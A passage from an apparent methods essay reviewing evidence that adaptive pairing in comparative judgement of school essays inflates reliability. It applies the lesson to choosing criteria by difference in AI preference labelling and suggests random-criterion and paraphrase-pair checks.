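These figures were too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. If judges decide by tossing coins, an essay that wins its first few comparisons will next meet other lucky essays. It will win about half of those comparisons, but its estimate will stay high because its opponents appear strong. With random pairing, it would meet ordinary essays, win half the time and fall back towards the average. The choice of pairs is ignorable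 because it depends only on recorded judgments, but the estimates are still too spread out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real judges. Examiners compared 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which students in England take at 16. One team judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs, with about 14 judgments per essay in each case. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, the figure fell to 0.82, which means that the share of variance due to error was six times as large as it had seemed. Random pairing gave only 0.70. (A later analysis put the last two figures at 0.84 and 0.72.)

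Although the adaptive scores looked far more reliable, the scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found that the random-pair scores also predicted the students' coursework marks and English Literature results better.

Supporters of the adaptive method accepted the criticism. Kimbell reports a study of International Baccalaureate essays in which the reliability was 0.95 but the rankings from two teams of judges correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so the size of the problem varies. He also describes simulations in which Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that reliability was inflated most in the early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing work at least 1.5 units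 apart and judging for at least 15 rounds, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5.

Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower. The question is fair because a comparison at a gap of 1.5 carries about 60% of the maximum information, compared with 90% at the original 0.67, so widening the gap gives up part of the efficiency that justified adapting. But the simulations suggest that with expert judges, adaptive pairing can reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. Kimbell therefore prefers to limit adaptation rather than abandon it.

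Choosing criteria by difference only partly resembles adaptive comparative judgement, which pairs essays that seem close in quality. A difference rule picks criteria on which two responses seem far apart, and that choice isn't ignorable, unlike the choice of essays. But in both cases a chance result affects what the judge compares next or what counts towards the score, and then makes the final result look more certain than it is. So a wide gap on five selected criteria is no better a reason for confidence than a reliability of 0.97 was for the essays.

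The checks that revealed the problem in schools would also work for criteria. A developer can have a second judge label a sample of pairs on randomly chosen criteria, then compare both sets of labels with human preferences. Pairs of paraphrases could serve the same purpose as Bramley and Wheadon's random data. If two responses have the same content and are equally well written, any preference label is false, so the share of these pairs that get one shows how often the system labels noise as a preference.
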